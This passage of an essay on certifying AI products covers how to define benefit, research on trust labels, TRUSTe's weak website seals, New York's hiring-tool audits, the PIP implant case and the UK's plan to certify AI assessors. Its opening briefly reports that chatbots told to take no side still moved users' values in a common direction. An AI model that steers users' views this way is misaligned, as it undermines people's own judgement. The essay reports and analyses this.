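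A certifier that aimed only to prevent harm still wouldn't be neutral, because it would have to decide, for example, whether flattery is a harm. The products wouldn't be neutral either. The chatbots in the value experiment had instructions to take no side, but they still moved people in a common direction. If certifiers refuse to look at such effects, developers will go on causing them without anyone checking. This is a good reason to measure and publish the effects, but not to let one certifier decide which are good.

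**Users could choose the goal.** The certifier would ask people what they want from a product and check later whether they got it. If a customer wants to save 50 pounds a month, the product would succeed if she saved that much. This respects her judgement and gives the certifier a definite outcome to measure. But some goals hurt other people, such as hiding money from a spouse, and some people ask for little because they have never had more, which is the worry Sen and Nussbaum had about satisfaction. The product can also influence the goal. Rahman and colleagues recommend recording people's values before they talk to a chatbot, and a certifier should likewise record their goals before they use the product.

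**Affected communities could define benefit.** Papakonstantinou and colleagues say a product can't credibly be certified as serving a community unless that community helped define what serving it means. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) makes a related proposal for an independent non-profit to run a scheme certifying AI in the public interest, with half of the representation from the Global South. Involving communities would probably reveal benefits and harms that experts in rich countries overlook. But communities disagree internally, and the people who attend meetings may not speak for the rest. Letting each community define benefit also conflicts with Papakonstantinou and colleagues' requirement that results be standardised and comparable. If customers in one town define benefit as quick answers and customers in another define it as patient explanations, the same grade will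 mean different things in each town.

**Several labels could compete.** Kosher, halal, vegan and organic labels are useful because none is meant to define good food for everybody. A disability group could similarly certify chatbots that work well with screen readers, and a teachers' group those that help pupils learn. A label that states whose view it represents is easier to defend than one that simply says "humane". Andalib Samandari, who helped develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that it represents only his team's view of what is humane, and that other cultures might want something different.

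ImpactBench partly does this. Anyone can propose new measures, and its "AI Nutrition Label" grades each kind of behaviour separately so that users can decide what matters to them. But the label also gives an overall grade, which requires someone to choose the weights. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of the ten models at avoiding harmful behaviour when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count every conversation equally, but fourth when they count every benchmark equally. The overall grade can also distract buyers from the grades they need. Luna gets a B- overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, but a parent choosing a homework helper needs the grades for promoting learning, where Luna gets an F and Sonnet a D-.

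## Do labels and certificates make products better, and when do they mislead?

Labels can steer buyers towards better products, though a parent who picks a homework helper by its overall grade may still choose badly. They can also give makers a reason to improve their products in order to qualify. Few AI products have held a certificate for long, so most of the evidence on either effect comes from surveys and from schemes for websites, hiring software and medical devices.

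### How people read a label

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label raised people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels can more readily ease worries about privacy and data protection than worries about the AI's performance.

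The survey is good evidence that labels persuade people. It can't show that people are right to be persuaded, because the participants had no way to find out whether a labelled system was any better. A worthless scheme with a convincing logo might have persuaded them just as well. The larger effect at high stakes is also worrying, because an undeserved label does the most damage there.

The wording of a label may matter less than certifiers hope. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no significant difference to people's attitudes or acceptance, except that it made them more likely to think the AI cared about their wellbeing, a quality no certifier checks.

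More detail doesn't always help either. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) is an interview study of labels that report technical measurements. Some interviewees worried that the figures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users, but others found that a figure such as power consumption made a model easier to grasp. Many wanted a central body to issue the labels, though one thought users should do it democratically.

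### Worse websites with better badges

Website seals from the 2000s allow a much stricter test. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine were the two best-known American schemes for certifying websites' privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular websites to see whether the certified ones were safer.

His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company where he sat on the advisory board. Its software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that websites offered, each on its own virtual computer, and checked for spyware.

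| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when he allowed for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail his tests.

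Edelman explains this as adverse selection, the process Akerlof described in the used-car market. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. An unknown site that wants to collect email addresses has more to gain from a seal than a shop whose customers already trust it. This does no harm if the certifier rejects bad applicants, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

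TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because it earned up to $7,999 a year from a certificate and nothing from a refusal. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that some people keep believing in such a seal because they learn slowly and judge it by the companies that had it earlier. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. These figures are approximate, because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. But they fit his account that the first members' good reputation helped sell the seal to less trustworthy companies.

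TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and still have ended up with a worse group than average, just as people in hospital are sicker than people outside it even if the treatment helps. Edelman didn't compare sites before and after certification, so his study can't rule this out. But a visitor deciding whether to type in her email address still needs to know how certified sites behave now.

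A better objection is that Edelman tested for things TRUSTe never promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. He answers that ordinary users take a trust seal as a sign of good business practice in general. If so, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

BBBOnLine did better, perhaps because it examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. However, three bad sites are too few to prove much. The advantage over other sites wasn't statistically significant, and the estimate was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. Strictness also held back the business. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in all, and later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

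### New York's compulsory audits

If the law requires every product to be assessed, makers of bad products can't gain an advantage by being keener to apply. New York City tried this with hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

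The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

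Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required audit reports and notices to applicants as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool, or no tool at all.

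Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published audit could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Some employers stopped using such tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helped applicants depends on the bias of human recruiters, whom nobody has to audit.

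The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits from 31 organisations. 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true figures could be worse, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose the tool in the example also screened 50 women whose sex nobody recorded. If it rejected all of them, it advanced only 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.53. If it advanced all of them, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. These limits are extreme because they assign all the missing people to one group at a time. When the researchers assumed instead that the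 missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Where there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and some have scored imaginary applicants with a random-number generator. Such an audit can't show how the tool treats anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide what access to seek and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data.

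Vendors and auditors still made large claims. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured "any biases" didn't influence its screening. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials hadn't used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

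The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to look for unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

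The department has since become tougher in general, with a new commissioner and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. But after two years of audits, nobody could tell whether the law had made hiring tools fairer. Wright and colleagues think null compliance makes this impossible to establish, because outsiders don't know which employers use the tools.

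### The certified breast implants

Unlike New York's auditors, the German safety firm TÜV Rheinland was working in an established field with clear rules when it certified breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV was PIP's notified body under the EU's rules for medical devices. PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time the products left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

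*Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it was never supposed to check the implants themselves. An assessor who vouches for a product after examining mainly its producer depends on the producer's honesty. PIP, the implant maker, knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived.

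Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed. A French court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court then reopened the case, and in 2021 another appeal ruling went against TÜV and awarded more than 13,000 women 3,000 euros each. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court's reason was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. An inspector could have discovered this by comparing the two figures, without cutting any implants open.

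Three months later a Paris court dismissed many other claims. In Germany the claimants lost everywhere. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and argues that a notified body couldn't have detected the fraud. A French criminal court recognised TÜV as one of PIP's victims, and Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the ruling became final. Being deceived by PIP doesn't rule out that TÜV was also careless.

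The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits, unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, says the case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's device rules, which now require unannounced audits.

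The gel figures suggest an easy check for AI assessors too. Someone assessing a bank's chatbot could ask the bank how many complaints it had forwarded to the vendor, then compare that number with the number of complaints in the vendor's file. If the bank had sent 400 and the file held 30, the assessor should stop relying on the file.

### What makes assessors stricter

PIP, TRUSTe's members and New York's employers all paid the people who assessed them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested what happens when that changes, using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when the true emissions were typically higher.

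For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that independent assessment can improve what it measures, and that it matters who pays the auditor. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the study doesn't show how much each change contributed. Checking auditors by repeating their measurements would also be harder for a chatbot's fairness than for chimney smoke.

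Few AI schemes assign the assessor or pay it from a common fund, so other pressures have to do more of the work.

Buyers can demand an assessment even when no law requires one, as business customers do when they ask software companies for SOC 2 reports. For the fuller kind of report, an accountant tests the company's controls over several months and lists each test with any exceptions, so a careful buyer learns much more from it than from a badge. The popularity of SOC 2 shows that buyers can get vendors assessed, but it is weaker evidence that those vendors keep data safer, because the vendor still pays the accountant and chooses which services the report covers.

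**Liability** makes mistakes expensive for the assessor. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, so a wrong one cost it little. Edelman would hold such certifiers liable for failing to take reasonable care. The 2021 ruling against TÜV shows how large the sums could be, at 3,000 euros for each of 13,000 women, or 39 million euros in total. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's commentary, warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud won't necessarily excuse them if a thorough inspection would have exposed it. The German results make liability an inconsistent deterrent. Heavy liability could also drive assessors away from the riskiest products, where they are needed most.

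Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate tests. UL Solutions began in the 1890s as a laboratory backed by American fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Insurers of AI agents have a similar motive if they bear enough of the loss themselves.

**Public registers** let outsiders check the assessor. Edelman could do his study because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published their member lists, and the Comptroller found problems the city had missed because employers had posted their audits. But New York has no central register, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want the city to keep every audit in one public place. Somebody could repeat Edelman's comparison for AI with a register of certified chatbots and a good set of test questions.

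### The UK's plan to certify the assessors

The British government has started with the assessors rather than the products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and names four barriers to a good market in independent assurance:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence exist, but none come from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
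- **Skills.** Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning as well as law, governance and standards.
- **Information.** Companies hesitate to show assessors their data and models, for fear of leaking secrets or weakening their security.
- **Innovation.** Researchers and developers have few places to work together on new ways of testing, and the market gives them little reason to invest in it.

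The department compared three options for improving quality. It left AI product certification out of scope, so the scheme would complement any product certification regime that emerged.

| Option | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Buyers can recognise qualified assessors, and newcomers get a way into the profession | It needs training courses that barely exist, and nobody has settled where the profession begins and ends |
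| Certify processes, such as a method for bias audits | Buyers get a similar service from different firms | It is slow and costly, and could freeze methods that experts still dispute |
| Accredit firms | A recognised mark, also useful abroad | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

The department chose to focus on people because it thought the market too immature for the other two options. It cited security certification as a cautionary example. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI method could be out of date by the time it was certified. Even for people, the department thought it too early for a regulated professional body, so it planned to begin with a consortium that would prepare for one. It also promised £11 million for new assurance tools.

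This is a reasonable order, since nobody can accredit firms against standards that don't exist. Qualifying auditors would also help with one of New York's problems, because a trained auditor should know not to score imaginary applicants at random. But a qualification doesn't change who pays the auditor or who decides what she may examine. The roadmap also treats assurance as an industry to expand, one that could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035, but a growing market can be a bad sign, as it was with TRUSTe.

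The consortium started work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each assurance job requires, and identify the information assessors need from their clients. This work is meant to lead to professional certification. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the industry advisory group, so the companies being assessed will have a say in what assessors may ask to see. Meanwhile, UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

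The map of information needs may be the most useful of the three tasks, because New York's auditors often lacked data, and training could not make up for that. The map will be voluntary, so a vendor can ignore it unless its customers insist on it. The bank could require the information on the map in its contract before it buys the chatbot.
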